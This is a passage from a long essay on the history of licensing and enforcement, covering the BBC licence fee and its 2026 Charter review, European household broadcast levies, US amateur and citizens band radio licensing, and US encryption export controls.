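The address database has also become less useful for finding evaders. When nearly everyone watched broadcast television, an unlicensed home was probably evading the fee. The BBC now estimates that, for the first time since 2020–21, more households watch nothing licensable than watch without paying. Households can declare that they need no licence, which pauses the letters, but they don't have to. BBC research in 2024 suggested that about half of those who did so were still watching licensable programmes. If so, these households account for up to £323 million of the lost income.

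Relying on home visits also affects who gets punished. Women made up 73.3 per cent of those prosecuted in 2025, and a review for the BBC attributed the imbalance partly to women being more likely to be at home when officers call.

In 2025–26 the BBC began combining outside data with its own to identify unlicensed homes that appeared to be using iPlayer, which brought in about £0.6 million. It is also working on ways to link individual BBC accounts to households. Because iPlayer runs on the BBC's own systems, the BBC could in principle check for a licence before showing a programme, but it cannot do this for live broadcasts that reach a home through an aerial or another company's service.

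### Charging the home instead

Germany removed the need to prove who had a receiver by charging every dwelling instead. Until 2012 its broadcasting fee depended on having a radio, a television or, from 2007, a computer that could receive programmes online. On 1 January 2013 the German states replaced it with a levy on each dwelling, at first €17.98 a month, which residents owe even if they have no device. People in Germany must register their address with the local authorities, which pass the data to the agency that collects the levy. Some people still refuse to pay, but the agency has their addresses and doesn't have to detect them. The levy raised more than planned, and the states cut it to €17.50 in 2015.

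One objection to the levy is that people who never watch or listen have to pay it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 2018 because being able to receive the programmes was a benefit, but ruled that nobody should pay twice for having a second home. Austria adopted a similar household charge in 2024, which ended the searches for unregistered sets that Berger and colleagues had studied.

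France had already made its fee easier to collect. From 2005 the tax office added it to the housing tax bill, and households without a television had to declare that they had none. By 2022 the fee was €138 a year. But the government was phasing out the housing tax on main homes, so it would soon need another way to collect the fee. In August 2022 Parliament abolished the fee as part of a cost-of-living package and gave the broadcasters a share of value added tax instead. Evasion does not seem to have been the main reason. As with Canada's radio licence in 1953, the government already had a tax that could raise the money.

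*BBC Charter Review*, by the media research firm Enders Analysis, compares changes in how European countries fund public broadcasters. Its summary attributes Germany's success to years of deliberation and consensus, and cites France and Italy as warnings about insecure funding. A general tax is easy to collect, but broadcasters funded by it have to compete with everything else the government wants to pay for.

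These cases suggest that a charge can survive the spread of devices only if it attaches to something else the state can count, such as homes or tax bills, and only for as long as that thing lasts. The 1946 licence worked in much the same way, because a television was a reasonable sign of a household that watched the BBC, and a household had an address. The state can change what the charge attaches to because the charge is meant to raise money. A levy on every home could not replace a licence meant to control what people do, because it gives the state no say over who may use a receiver.

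### The Charter review in December 2026

The BBC's Royal Charter, which sets out its purposes and governance, expires on 31 December 2027. The government opened its review with a consultation in December 2025 and was due to publish its preferred policy in a white paper by the end of 2026. The BBC wants a "universal" system because 94 per cent of adults use its services each month but fewer than 80 per cent of households pay the licence fee.

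In late November 2026 the Sunday Times reported that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, planned to make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the £180 licence fee from 2028, even if they watched nothing from the BBC. YouTube and TikTok would be exempt, according to Inquisitr's *Netflix subscribers would pay £180 BBC licence fee under Nandy plan* (2026). Streaming companies know who their subscribers are, so the law could require them to file reports like those television dealers once made. But people can cancel or share a subscription more easily than they can hide a home.

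The research firm Ampere Analysis estimated that extending the licence fee to streaming could bring the BBC an extra £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). That seems high, because at £180 each it would take nearly 9 million new payers, and the BBC's figures imply that only about 7 million homes and other premises have no licence.

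The plan met immediate opposition. More than 600,000 people had signed a petition against it by 1 December, according to *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (Hibbs, 2026), and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "we haven't made a decision". The cabinet was divided, and the Trump administration objected that the change would harm American companies. *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC's funding fix?* (Timson, 2026) reported that a household levy was under discussion again by 4 December.

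One version would add the charge to council tax, the local tax on homes. Kellner (2026), in *A progressive way to pay for the BBC*, puts evasion of council tax at 4 per cent, against 12 per cent for the licence fee, and calculates that a flat charge of £143 per household would raise the same £4 billion. He also expects the BBC to save almost £200 million a year, which he says it spends on fighting evasion. But that sum covers all collection, including from people who pay willingly, and councils would have some costs of their own.

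A new Charter is due to take effect on 1 January 2028. The BBC has extended its main collection contract, with the outsourcing company Capita, until June 2030.

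## Amateur radio since 1912: a licence that survived

Receiver and television licences existed mainly to raise money. The American amateur radio licence, by contrast, was free when it began in 1912, and it covers people who transmit. Amateurs, or "hams", talk to each other by radio as an unpaid hobby and often build or alter their own equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) still licenses each of them individually. They held 735,304 licences on 10 April 2026, according to *FCC License Counts* (2026) from their national association, the American Radio Relay League (ARRL).

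### The Radio Act of 1912

No American law restricted amateur transmitters until late 1912. Amateur and commercial stations crowded the airwaves in the industrial north-east, and the amateurs sometimes dominated, according to the website United States Early Radio History. When the Titanic sank in April 1912, interference from amateurs delayed its distress signal, according to Middle Tennessee State University's online encyclopedia of the First Amendment. Congress passed the Radio Act four months later.

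Under the Act, anyone whose transmissions crossed state lines, or disturbed the reception of signals from other states, needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. A court could fine an offender up to $500 and confiscate the apparatus. The station and the person in charge of it needed separate licences. Amateurs had to keep to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which commercial operators then had little use for. They could use at most 1 kilowatt of power, or half that within five nautical miles of a naval or military station. A licensed operator who deliberately interfered with other stations also committed an offence.

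The Department of Commerce and Labor's *Regulations Governing Radio Communication* (1913) set out the details of the examination. Candidates had to know their apparatus and the rules on interference, and to send and receive Morse code at five words a minute, so that they could recognise a distress call or an official order to keep off the air. People who lived too far from an examiner could get a second-grade licence by satisfying an inspector in writing. The department acknowledged that its "means for enforcing the radio laws are limited". It dealt with ships and commercial stations first, and let amateurs transmit while their applications were pending.

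The Act took effect on 13 December, four months after it passed. In those four months only 1,185 amateur stations got licences, a fraction of those known to be active, according to the amateur radio blog KB6NU (2012). The unlicensed stations did not yet need a licence, so the low number is not evidence of mass evasion. By 1917 there were about 6,000 licensed amateurs. Wartime restrictions began that year, and the licences must have made them easier to impose, since each one recorded where the station was and allowed the President to close it.

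The Federal Radio Commission took over regulation in 1927 and the FCC replaced it in 1934. Amateurs kept a licence of their own throughout.

### Grades and call signs

The FCC now issues three grades of amateur licence. The Technician licence requires an examination of 35 questions, the General another 35, and the Amateur Extra 50 more, according to a 2014 FCC order. Each higher grade gives access to more of the spectrum. Technicians mainly use frequencies above 30 MHz, where signals seldom carry far beyond the horizon. The higher grades get much more of the short-wave bands below 30 MHz, where the upper atmosphere can bend signals back to earth thousands of kilometres away. The power limit is usually 1,500 watts, but it is lower for Technicians on short wave. Because short-wave signals cross borders, international regulations cover them too, and until 2003 countries had to test amateurs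 in Morse code before letting them use the short-wave bands.

The FCC gives each amateur a unique call sign, a short string of letters and numbers, which amateurs must announce regularly while they transmit. The licence records are public, so anyone who hears a call sign can look up its holder.

With a few exceptions, amateur sets need no equipment authorisation before sale, so the FCC relies mostly on vetting the person. ARRL (2010) argued against introducing authorisation because amateur radio is "in essence an experimental radio service" and the requirement would make equipment scarcer or more expensive.

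### What holders get for it

*U. S. Amateur Radio Data* (Greiner, 2024) reports that a new or renewed licence has cost $35 since April 2022. The licence lasts ten years, so the fee works out to $3.50 a year, and the hours of study are probably a bigger burden for most people. In return, the holder can legally use many more frequencies and far more power than someone limited to low-power devices that need no licence.

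Holders also get some help against interference. A receiver is hard to detect, but a transmitter is useful only if somebody can hear it, and the people who hear an unlicensed station on an amateur band are mostly amateurs with a reason to complain. Several complained about one on 146.415 MHz in Los Angeles. In March 2026 an FCC agent used direction finding to trace the signal to a house in Bell, California, whose resident had no amateur licence. The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026), dated almost twelve weeks later on 28 May, ordered the resident to stop, warned of fines, seizure of the equipment and prison, and asked for a reply within ten days.

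Status among other amateurs is harder to measure. Amateurs have been able to choose their own call signs since the mid-1990s, and many seem to care about their licence grade. Extra licences rose from 147,369 at the end of 2018 to 157,889 in April 2026, although total licences fell. Some Extra holders wanted the additional frequencies, but a General licence already allows worldwide contacts, so pride probably plays a part.

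### Volunteer monitors

Amateurs do much of the listening for the FCC. For more than 85 years ARRL ran a network of Official Observers, who helped other amateurs keep to the rules. It had more than 700 of them while it was preparing a replacement, the Volunteer Monitor programme. The FCC proposed this programme after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff, and ARRL's board approved it in July 2018. ARRL trains and vets the monitors, who collect evidence of good and bad conduct, and keeps their names from the public. It refers flagrant violations to the FCC, which gives these cases priority, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*. The new programme is smaller than the old one, with a limit of 250 monitors, and ARRL had filled every place by 2026.

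ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) gives 4,439 hours of monitoring for that month, equivalent to about six people listening around the clock across all the amateur bands in the country. The programme's coordinator sent 11 advisory notices, which are informal warnings, and at least five concerned amateurs who had used frequencies their licence grade did not allow. Such warnings work on people who have a call sign and a licence to lose, but are much less use against someone with neither. By mid-2026 ARRL had posted only January's report for that year, so it is hard to say how active the programme is now.

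### Who runs the examination, and what is in it

Amateurs also took over the examinations. The Communications Amendments Act of 1982 let the FCC use unpaid volunteers as examiners and stop licensing citizens band users individually. It also permitted licences to run for ten years instead of five, which reduced the FCC's paperwork. Clift (1982) told ARRL's members in *"RFI Bill" Becomes Law* that the Act would help keep standards high. The FCC set up the volunteer system in 1983 and handed over the pool of examination questions in 1986.

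Under the same budget pressure, the FCC abolished operator licensing in various other radio services in February 1984. Commissioner James Quello thought that licensing technicians could be worthwhile, but he voted for abolition. Quello (1984), in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*, wrote that the FCC had been unwilling to pay for proper tests or to update them often enough to stop the questions from circulating, and that the programme had become "essentially a paper exercise". Amateurs, by contrast, had an association willing to organise their examinations, and the international Morse rule would have prevented the FCC from dropping amateur testing altogether.

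The volunteers have sometimes been stricter than the regulator. When the FCC proposed reducing the number of examiners at each session from three to two, ARRL and most other commenters objected. The FCC kept three, accepting that a third examiner reduced errors and fraud, according to ARRL's *FCC Okays Changes to Amateur Radio Exam Credit*. It also allowed examiners to supervise candidates remotely. In *Delete, Delete, Delete* (October 2025), the FCC moved to repeal the rules tying the coordinating organisations to regions, because remote examinations had made them unnecessary.

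The Morse test disappeared more slowly. The FCC proposed ending it in the early 1980s but backed down. In 1991 it created a Technician licence without Morse, which the international rules allowed because Technicians used frequencies above 30 MHz. In 1999 it decided to cut the test for the higher grades to five words a minute, the same speed as in 1913. The FCC (2000) described this as the greatest reduction that the international rules permitted. An international conference changed those rules in 2003 and let each country decide whether to require the test. ARRL asked the FCC to keep it for the Extra licence. According to ARRL, the FCC called the test "an unnecessary regulatory burden". The FCC ended it for everyone on 23 February 2007.

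### Licence numbers

The figures up to 2016 come from ARRL's *License Timetable*, and the early ones are clearly rounded. The 2018 figure is from ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019).

| Year | Licensed amateurs | Rule changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 1,200 | Licensing begins, 1912 |
| 1930 | 19,000 | New short-wave bands, 1924 |
| 1940 | 56,000 | Examinations in person, 1933 |
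| 1960 | 230,000 | Novice licence for beginners, 1951 |
| 1975 | 260,091 | More frequencies reserved for higher grades, 1960s |
| 1990 | 502,677 | Volunteer examiners, 1983; ten-year licences, 1984 |
| 1996 | 711,759 | Technician licence without Morse, 1991 |
| 2007 | 655,842 | Morse test ends, 2007 |
| 2016 | 742,787 | Remote examinations, 2014 |
| End of 2018 | 755,430 | – |
| April 2026 | 735,304 | $35 fee, 2022 |

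Easier entry seems to have brought people in. The number of licensed amateurs fell from 685,308 in 2002 to 655,842 in 2007, then grew for years after the Morse test ended. The earlier rise of more than 200,000 in the early 1990s was partly due to a change in licence terms. Licences issued before 1984 ran for five years and later ones for ten, so hardly any can have expired between 1989 and 1993. People who gave up the hobby or died in those years were mostly still counted.

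The list still includes such people. In August 2016, letters went out to 238 licensed amateurs, and 62 came back because the address was bad. Greiner thought from the names that most of the 62 had probably died, and estimated that there were really about 558,000 amateurs. The sample is small and some of the 62 may only have moved, but the official total is evidently too high.

Since 2018 the number of Technicians has fallen by 22,709, more than the total has. Greiner suspects that many people get what he calls a "one-day license" and never renew it. The new fee may have put some of them off renewing, though $3.50 a year is not much for anyone who uses a radio.

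### Transmitting without a licence

Nobody knows how many people transmit on amateur bands without a licence, so there is no evasion rate to compare with the BBC's 12 per cent. Handheld transmitters that cover these bands now sell online for a few tens of dollars, and buyers do not have to show a licence. A software-defined radio, which uses software for much of what circuits did in older radios, can cover a very wide range of frequencies, and its owner can change how it works by installing new software. There is little published evidence on how often people use either kind of radio illegally.

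The problem is older than these devices. In 2010, ARRL reported "many recent instances" of unlicensed people using modified or imported citizens band sets on the amateur bands, most often between 28.0 and 28.5 MHz. Truck stops and specialist shops sold some of these sets as amateur radio equipment, which is exempt from the authorisation that citizens band sets need. ARRL thought the existing rules were adequate but called their enforcement "complicated and resource-intensive", and it wanted the FCC to pursue the sellers. The alternative was to end the exemption and require approval for all amateur equipment, and ARRL's members would have borne much of the cost.

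The FCC mostly acts when somebody suffers interference. In 2025 it issued a notice of unlicensed operation after a handheld radio disrupted a Virginia county's public safety system, according to the law firm Pillsbury's newsletter, *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025). It fined a licensed amateur $34,000, the record in an amateur case, for transmitting on US Forest Service frequencies while crews were fighting a fire in Idaho, as This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee* (2025) reported.

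If every unlicensed user faced a fine that large, a chance of about one in 10,000 of being fined each year would outweigh the licence fee. But the resident in Bell got a warning first, even after several complaints and a visit from an agent with direction-finding equipment. Someone who buys a handheld set, talks to a friend a mile away and disturbs nobody is very unlikely to get even a warning letter.

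### Enforced or valued?

Most amateurs therefore probably do not stay licensed out of fear of the FCC. The FCC had closed offices and cut field staff by 2018, and the number of volunteers listening for violations fell too, yet the number of licences is only 2.7 per cent lower than at the end of that year. This is weak evidence, because licences last ten years, so their number changes slowly, and many amateurs may not have noticed the cuts. But the system has worked with little enforcement since 1913, when the government gave amateurs the lowest priority.

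It seems to matter more that an unlicensed person can't get most of what amateurs want from the hobby. Anyone can buy the radio, but other amateurs expect to hear a call sign and can check it in seconds. An impostor could use someone else's, but a listener might know the real holder. People who want to enter contests, run a repeater (a station that relays other people's signals) or rise through the licence grades must use their own call sign. For them, a few evenings of study is little to ask. People who want none of this gain little from a licence, and some of them evidently do without one.

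Enforcement still matters because it protects the licence's value. If nobody dealt with deliberate interference, the bands would become less pleasant to use and fewer people would study for a licence. The FCC can control interference with a handful of cases, because one persistent offender can annoy hundreds of amateurs, who will help to find him. Enforcement would be much harder if millions of people wanted to talk on the same frequencies without taking an examination.

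Amateur radio has never faced that test, because fewer than one American in 400 holds a licence. People who wanted a two-way radio for everyday use mostly used other services. In 1958 the FCC took the 11-metre band from amateurs and opened it to these users under a new citizens band licence that required no examination.

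## Citizens band radio in the United States, 1958 to 1983

The FCC intended citizens band (CB) radio for people who wanted a cheap two-way radio and had little interest in how it worked. It had run a general citizens service since 1945, but makers offered few affordable sets for its frequencies, and by 1958 the FCC had issued only 40,000 licences. These figures come from *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Sets for the new band, at 27 MHz, cost less to make. They put out a few watts, enough to reach several miles, and all users shared the same 23 channels. Applicants posted a form and a fee, and did not have to pass an examination or explain why they needed a radio.

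At first the FCC put few restrictions on what people said. As complaints grew and the channels filled up, it tried to keep them free for business and necessary personal messages, and in 1965 it banned "nonessential" communications. In its annual report for that year, the FCC (1965) wrote that mounting violations, "especially by individuals", were straining its enforcement. The new rules made ordinary chat an offence, and violations increased.

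### The boom

CB use grew rapidly in 1974. Congress had just lowered the national speed limit to 55 miles an hour, and truck drivers used CB to tell each other where the police had set up radar and which weighing stations were open. Early in 1975 the FCC cut the price of a five-year licence from $20 to $4, which was less than the $5.35 the government charged for a copy of the rules. The number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of that year. GAO expected the lower fee to bring in some unlicensed users, but growth had already picked up the year before, so it is hard to tell how many it brought in.

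Official figures for the boom don't always agree. *C B Radio* (1976), a newspaper article by FCC commissioner Quello, gives 1,530,824 "new licensees" for 1975, but this is so close to GAO's count of all licences that June that it is probably a total. Applications were then arriving at about 600,000 a month. By June 1977 the rate was a million a month, according to the FCC's *Request for Authority to Dispose of Records* (1977), which asked the National Archives for permission to destroy 7,800 cubic feet of old forms. That rate can't have lasted long, because GAO's *FCC Can Further Improve Its Licensing Activities* (1983) shows only 2.8 million applications in all of fiscal year 1978, including a small number for radio-controlled models. The FCC had stopped charging for licences at the start of 1977, after losing a court case over its fees, and this may have contributed to the peak.

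The October 1976 total in the table is from a letter in the White House papers filed with Keller (1976), *White House Meeting on CB Radio*. The 1978 total is from another GAO report, Eschwege (1978), *The Role of Field Operations in the Federal Communications Commission's Regulatory Structure*.

| Date | CB licences | Applications per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1974 | 1.1 million | – |
| June 1975 | 1.5 million | – |
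| Spring 1976 | – | about 600,000 |
| October 1976 | over 5 million | – |
| June 1977 | – | 1,000,000 |
| 1978 | 13.4 million | 236,000 |
| 1980 | – | 68,000 |
| 1982 | – | 51,000 |

In 1978, seven in ten of all the FCC's licensees were CB users.

In 1975 an FCC examiner could spend only about two minutes on each application, and the backlog still grew until people were waiting months for a licence. Many used their new radios while they waited. In 1976 the FCC introduced a temporary permit, which let buyers start transmitting as soon as they had posted the application. This removed one cause of unlicensed use, but the FCC no longer decided on an application before the applicant went on the air.

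### A call sign that nobody used

GAO's auditors went through the FCC's records, watched its enforcement teams and sent questionnaires to business users and state officials. The FCC had cited 9,600 CB violations in fiscal year 1974. A quarter were for failing to give a call sign, 13 per cent for using the wrong channel and 11 per cent for talking too long. People had to stop after five minutes and then stay silent for another five. Of the business users who answered, 62 per cent got through on the first attempt half the time or less. Most of those who planned to give up their licences, or were undecided, still needed a radio. The most common complaint was that hobbyists' chatter filled the channels.

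Complaints grew with the number of sets, as one would expect with transmitters. In fiscal year 1975 the FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB, more than half of all its complaints about radio interference. Many came from people whose televisions the signals disrupted. But the FCC could do little about a complaint if it couldn't tell who was transmitting. The licence was supposed to make users identifiable by giving each one a call sign, as the amateur licence does, but many went by nicknames such as Silver Fox and Mule Skinner. The FCC then had to trace the signal with direction-finding equipment, which took up to an hour per offender, and many offenders were in moving vehicles.

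Amateurs use their call signs because other amateurs expect it. CB users didn't expect this of each other, and anyone planning to break another rule had good reason to stay unidentified. GAO wanted the FCC to consider making manufacturers build in a device that would identify each transmitter automatically. The FCC thought it would take six to eight years for most sets to have one. The agency would also have had to record every resale and catch people who tampered with the device. It never required the device on CB sets.

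### Why the unlicensed had less to fear

The FCC's powers favoured people who had never applied for a licence, because it could fine only licence holders. From 1962 it could fine them $100 for each rule broken, up to $500, although it usually cut each $100 to $25. In fiscal years 1972 to 1974 it imposed 2,272 of these fines and collected 1,377, worth about $106,000 in all. It could send unlicensed users a warning letter or ask the Justice Department to prosecute them. It asked for prosecution only in the most serious cases, because it thought a criminal charge too severe for the rest.

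For most unlicensed users, the fine F in f < p × F was close to zero, so even a $4 fee was more than the expected penalty. Someone who meant to use an illegal amplifier or talk for an hour was safer without a licence, because a licence holder would be fined for the same offence that would get an unlicensed user a letter.

Nobody knew how many CB users were unlicensed. The FCC estimated that unlicensed users made up about a third of serious violators, and others put them at 50 to 80 per cent of all violators. Neither figure measures the share of all users who had no licence, because both leave out people who broke no other rule. The closest figure comes from FCC inspections of trucks with CB radios, which found that nearly 57 per cent of the operators had no licence. Truck drivers were probably more likely than other users to be unlicensed, because many used CB to avoid the police.

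The FCC wanted 13 travelling teams to enforce the CB rules, but could afford only four by 1975. Eschwege found five teams in 1978, when the whole field operations bureau had 499 posts to cover all kinds of radio. The team at Powder Springs, Georgia, covered seven states with eight people, including a secretary. About once a month it sent six men to one area for several days to trace violators and inspect their stations. The FCC's field offices fined just over 1,400 CB users in fiscal year 1977, or about one user for every 9,600 licences in 1978.

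An internal study in 1976 found that these visits improved compliance and that more frequent visits would improve it further. Headquarters asked for smaller teams that could return to the same cities more often. The supervisor in Georgia kept his larger team and rarely returned to the same city, because he preferred to give some service to more people. His approach was the opposite of what Kleiman recommends for an authority with too many offenders and too few staff.

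The FCC retreated from one rule it could not enforce, the ban on chat. In August 1975 it removed chat from the list of prohibited uses, without adding it to the permitted ones, and said it would generally stop monitoring hobby conversations. To prove that a conversation was unnecessary, someone had to record and transcribe it, and almost six million licensed transmitters were then in use.

### The end of the individual licence

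The White House considered abolishing the CB licence in 1976. The President's Council of Economic Advisers thought the licence did nothing for law enforcement. But when officials met the main manufacturers and user groups on 1 June, the groups and manufacturers all wanted to keep it. They said that it reminded users that they were responsible for their sets, and some suggested that shops could issue it at the point of sale, as with firearms. Lynn May, a White House aide, had expected users to see the licence as a costly nuisance, and after the meeting saw no sense in pursuing the idea of abolishing it. However, the people at the meeting ran companies, clubs and volunteer emergency groups, so they were not typical CB users, and probably none of them represented truck drivers without licences.

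In February 1978 Congress allowed the FCC to fine unlicensed operators and raised the maximum fine to $2,000 for each violation. This closed the gap that GAO had criticised, but the FCC still had to find the offenders and had trouble collecting the fines. The Justice Department had been reluctant to pursue small unpaid fines, although some officials hoped it would be more willing to pursue larger ones.

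Four years later Congress passed the *Communications Amendments Act of 1982*, which let the FCC "by rule authorize the operation of radio stations without individual licenses" in the citizens band and for radio-controlled models. Users still had to obey the FCC's rules, and the FCC could still inspect their stations. Individual CB licences ended the following spring, on 28 April 1983 by the usual account.

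The paperwork alone does not explain why the licence ended when it did, since the paperwork would have been a far greater burden in 1977. Applications had fallen by 78 per cent since 1978, and according to GAO the FCC expected ending the licence to save only about ten of the roughly 500 staff-years it spent on applications of all kinds. But by 1982 the licence did so little that even a small administrative cost was hard to justify. It raised no money and tested nobody, and its call signs did not identify the people the FCC was looking for. The FCC's *Part 95 Personal Radio Service Reform* (2017), a draft order, says that Congress acted because the benefits of individually licensing so many low-power stations did not justify the administrative cost.

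### One Act, two licences

The same Act allowed volunteers to run amateur examinations, which helped the FCC keep the amateur licence when money was short. CB users and amateurs both transmitted on shared frequencies under the same regulator, which could not afford to police either group closely.

In 1978 CB users outnumbered amateurs by more than 25 to 1, so an amateur who broke the rules was much more likely to attract the FCC's attention. This can't be the whole explanation for the difference, because the FCC already had trouble with CB in 1965, when the service was far smaller. Amateurs also valued their licences, which they had studied for and could lose. A CB licence cost only $4, and a user who lost one could carry on transmitting under the same nickname.

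The Act also let the FCC recruit CB users as unpaid monitors, who could report violations and send advisory notices as amateur monitors did. But a monitor who heard only a nickname such as "Silver Fox" did not know whom to notify. Volunteers could take over much of the work of amateur licensing because amateurs identified themselves, and recruiting volunteers could not give CB users a reason to do the same.

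### What a licence by rule keeps

Today a person of any age can use a CB radio without applying to anyone. According to the FCC's page on the service, the exceptions are foreign governments and their representatives, federal agencies, and anyone under a current FCC cease-and-desist order. So the FCC can still withdraw permission from one person, but it has to identify that person first.

The rules on equipment also continued. CB sets may transmit with up to 4 watts, or 12 watts at peak in single sideband, a mode that fits speech into a narrower channel. Users must not attach an amplifier, and under the FCC's rules before 2017, anyone who did lost the authority to transmit. The FCC presumed that a person had used an amplifier if it found one on the premises along with other evidence of too much power, so its engineers did not have to catch the amplifier in operation.

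Equipment authorisation is probably the most useful of these rules, because most people comply with it without trying. Users may operate only approved models, so an unmodified set stays on the CB channels and within the power limit even if its owner has never read the rules. Since 1968, the FCC has had broad powers over the makers and sellers of equipment that may cause interference.

The FCC has since applied the same arrangement to other services. In 1996 it authorised a new low-power service by rule, partly for hearing aids and health monitoring, so that individuals would not have to apply for licences. Family Radio Service walkie-talkies also need no individual licence. The General Mobile Radio Service shares channels with them but allows more power and range, and its users still need individual licences. In 2010 the FCC proposed either licensing this service by rule as well or lengthening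 its licences (Federal Register, 2010), but the 2017 draft kept individual licences.

That draft also removed a limit on long-distance CB contacts. Enforcing it required listening to people's transmissions, whereas the FCC could enforce the power limit at the factory.

### How well the rules on makers held

Authorising equipment works only if the standard it must meet is strict enough. In July 1977 the FCC's field bureau concluded that about 55 per cent of complaints about CB interference with television were partly due to transmitters that did too little to suppress unwanted signals on other frequencies. The FCC's standard was too weak to prevent this, so an approved set could interfere with a neighbour's television without anyone breaking a rule. Eschwege was told in 1978 that the standard was still in force.

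Amplifiers were harder to control because people wanted them. In 1975 a CB user could buy one for less than $85 that raised a set's power to about ten times the legal limit. In January of that year the FCC banned the sale, import and use of amplifiers that could work on CB frequencies. Manufacturers had been openly advertising them for CB. The ban gave the FCC a way to stop this, but it did nothing about the amplifiers people already had.

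Sellers also used the exemption for amateur equipment to avoid authorisation, as ARRL complained in 2010. An inspector who finds a modified or imported CB radio in a shop can't easily tell what kind of customer will buy it. Software-defined radios add to the problem because their owners can alter them after the sale.

In November 2000 Congress passed *Public Law 106-521*, which let states and local governments ban certain violations of the FCC's rules on CB equipment and enforce the bans themselves. This suggests that illegal equipment was still a nuisance 25 years after the amplifier ban, and that the FCC was not dealing with enough of it. There seem to be no reliable counts of such equipment. Most users probably had ordinary approved sets, since these were cheap and did what they wanted. The rules on makers worked fairly well for these users, but much less well for those who sought more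 power.

That may be good enough for controlling interference, because a few thousand powerful stations are a nuisance to the people near them but don't make the band useless for everyone else.

In 1992 Congress used equipment authorisation for a different purpose, when it tried to stop people from eavesdropping on mobile phone calls. The analogue phones of the time sent speech unencrypted, so people could listen to calls with a scanner, a receiver that searches many frequencies for signals. The law, now in section 302a of title 47 of the U.S. Code, required the FCC to refuse authorisation to scanners that could receive the cellular bands, or that users could readily alter to do so. A ban on making or importing such scanners followed in 1994. Like a crystal set, a scanner causes no interference that neighbours could report, so a rule on makers was more practical than a rule on listeners.

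But people could keep the scanners they already owned, and one listener was enough to do harm. In December 1996 a couple in Florida used a scanner to record a conference call between Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and other Republican leaders, one of whom was on a mobile phone. The recording reached the newspapers within weeks. The ban made such scanners scarcer, but the change to digital phones mostly ended this kind of eavesdropping, because an ordinary scanner could not turn their signals back into speech.

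## Encryption export controls, from the 1970s to the present

Encryption protects a message even from people who can receive the signal. It scrambles the message with a mathematical procedure and a secret number called a key, and anyone with the key can reverse the process. If the procedure has no flaws, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another. Each binary digit, or bit, added to the key's length doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long as finding a 40-bit key.

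The United States requires a licence to export encryption, but not to use it within the country. In the 1990s it used this requirement to keep strong encryption out of most exported software. Copies reached other countries anyway, but the controls lasted until 2000, and parts of them are still in force.

### Encryption as a weapon

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone except governments and armies used strong encryption, so American law treated it as a weapon. It was on the US Munitions List, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on applications.

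University research began to upset this arrangement in the late 1970s. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could break the export laws. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. From 1980 the NSA reviewed papers that researchers chose to send it before publication, and it asked for very few changes.

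Diffie and Landau (2000) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that even if the government could not control research, it could still influence which products people used. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and favoured looser controls.

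A munitions licence normally covered a particular product and customer. The State Department had no deadline for its decision, and no court could review it. Software companies much preferred the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent, and it reviewed each product only once.

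In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on easier treatment for mass-market programs with weak encryption. A program could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two approved algorithms with a 40-bit key and users could not alter the encryption. Many programs used public-key cryptography to exchange that secret key, and the public key was limited to 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than secret keys because they can be broken by quicker methods than trying every possibility. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could export much stronger encryption, and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get a licence for it.

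### How the 40-bit limit decayed

A 40-bit limit fixes the number of possible keys but not the time or money needed to try them. Diffie and Landau estimate that a 1992 personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to decrypt an order form encrypted by the exportable version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 machine. By January 1997 the time was down to three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

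In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used 56-bit keys, for its own unclassified data. In June 1997 the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the NSA told a House committee that the government could not break such encryption by brute force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to show how cheaply it could be done. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the cost at under $250,000. In July 1998 the machine, which had about 1,500 custom chips, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It tried an average of 89 billion keys a second and found the right one after testing about a quarter of the possible keys. Six months later, with help from nearly 100,000 computers on the internet, it found another in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF's *Cracking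 DES*).

The table gives the time needed to try every key. On average, a search finds the right key in half that time. EFF's machine worked only on DES, so the other figures in the last column are for a hypothetical machine of about the same speed.

| Key length | Number of keys | MIT student's computer, 1996 (830,000 keys a second) | EFF's machine, 1998 (90 billion keys a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
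| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | about 2,750 years | about 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

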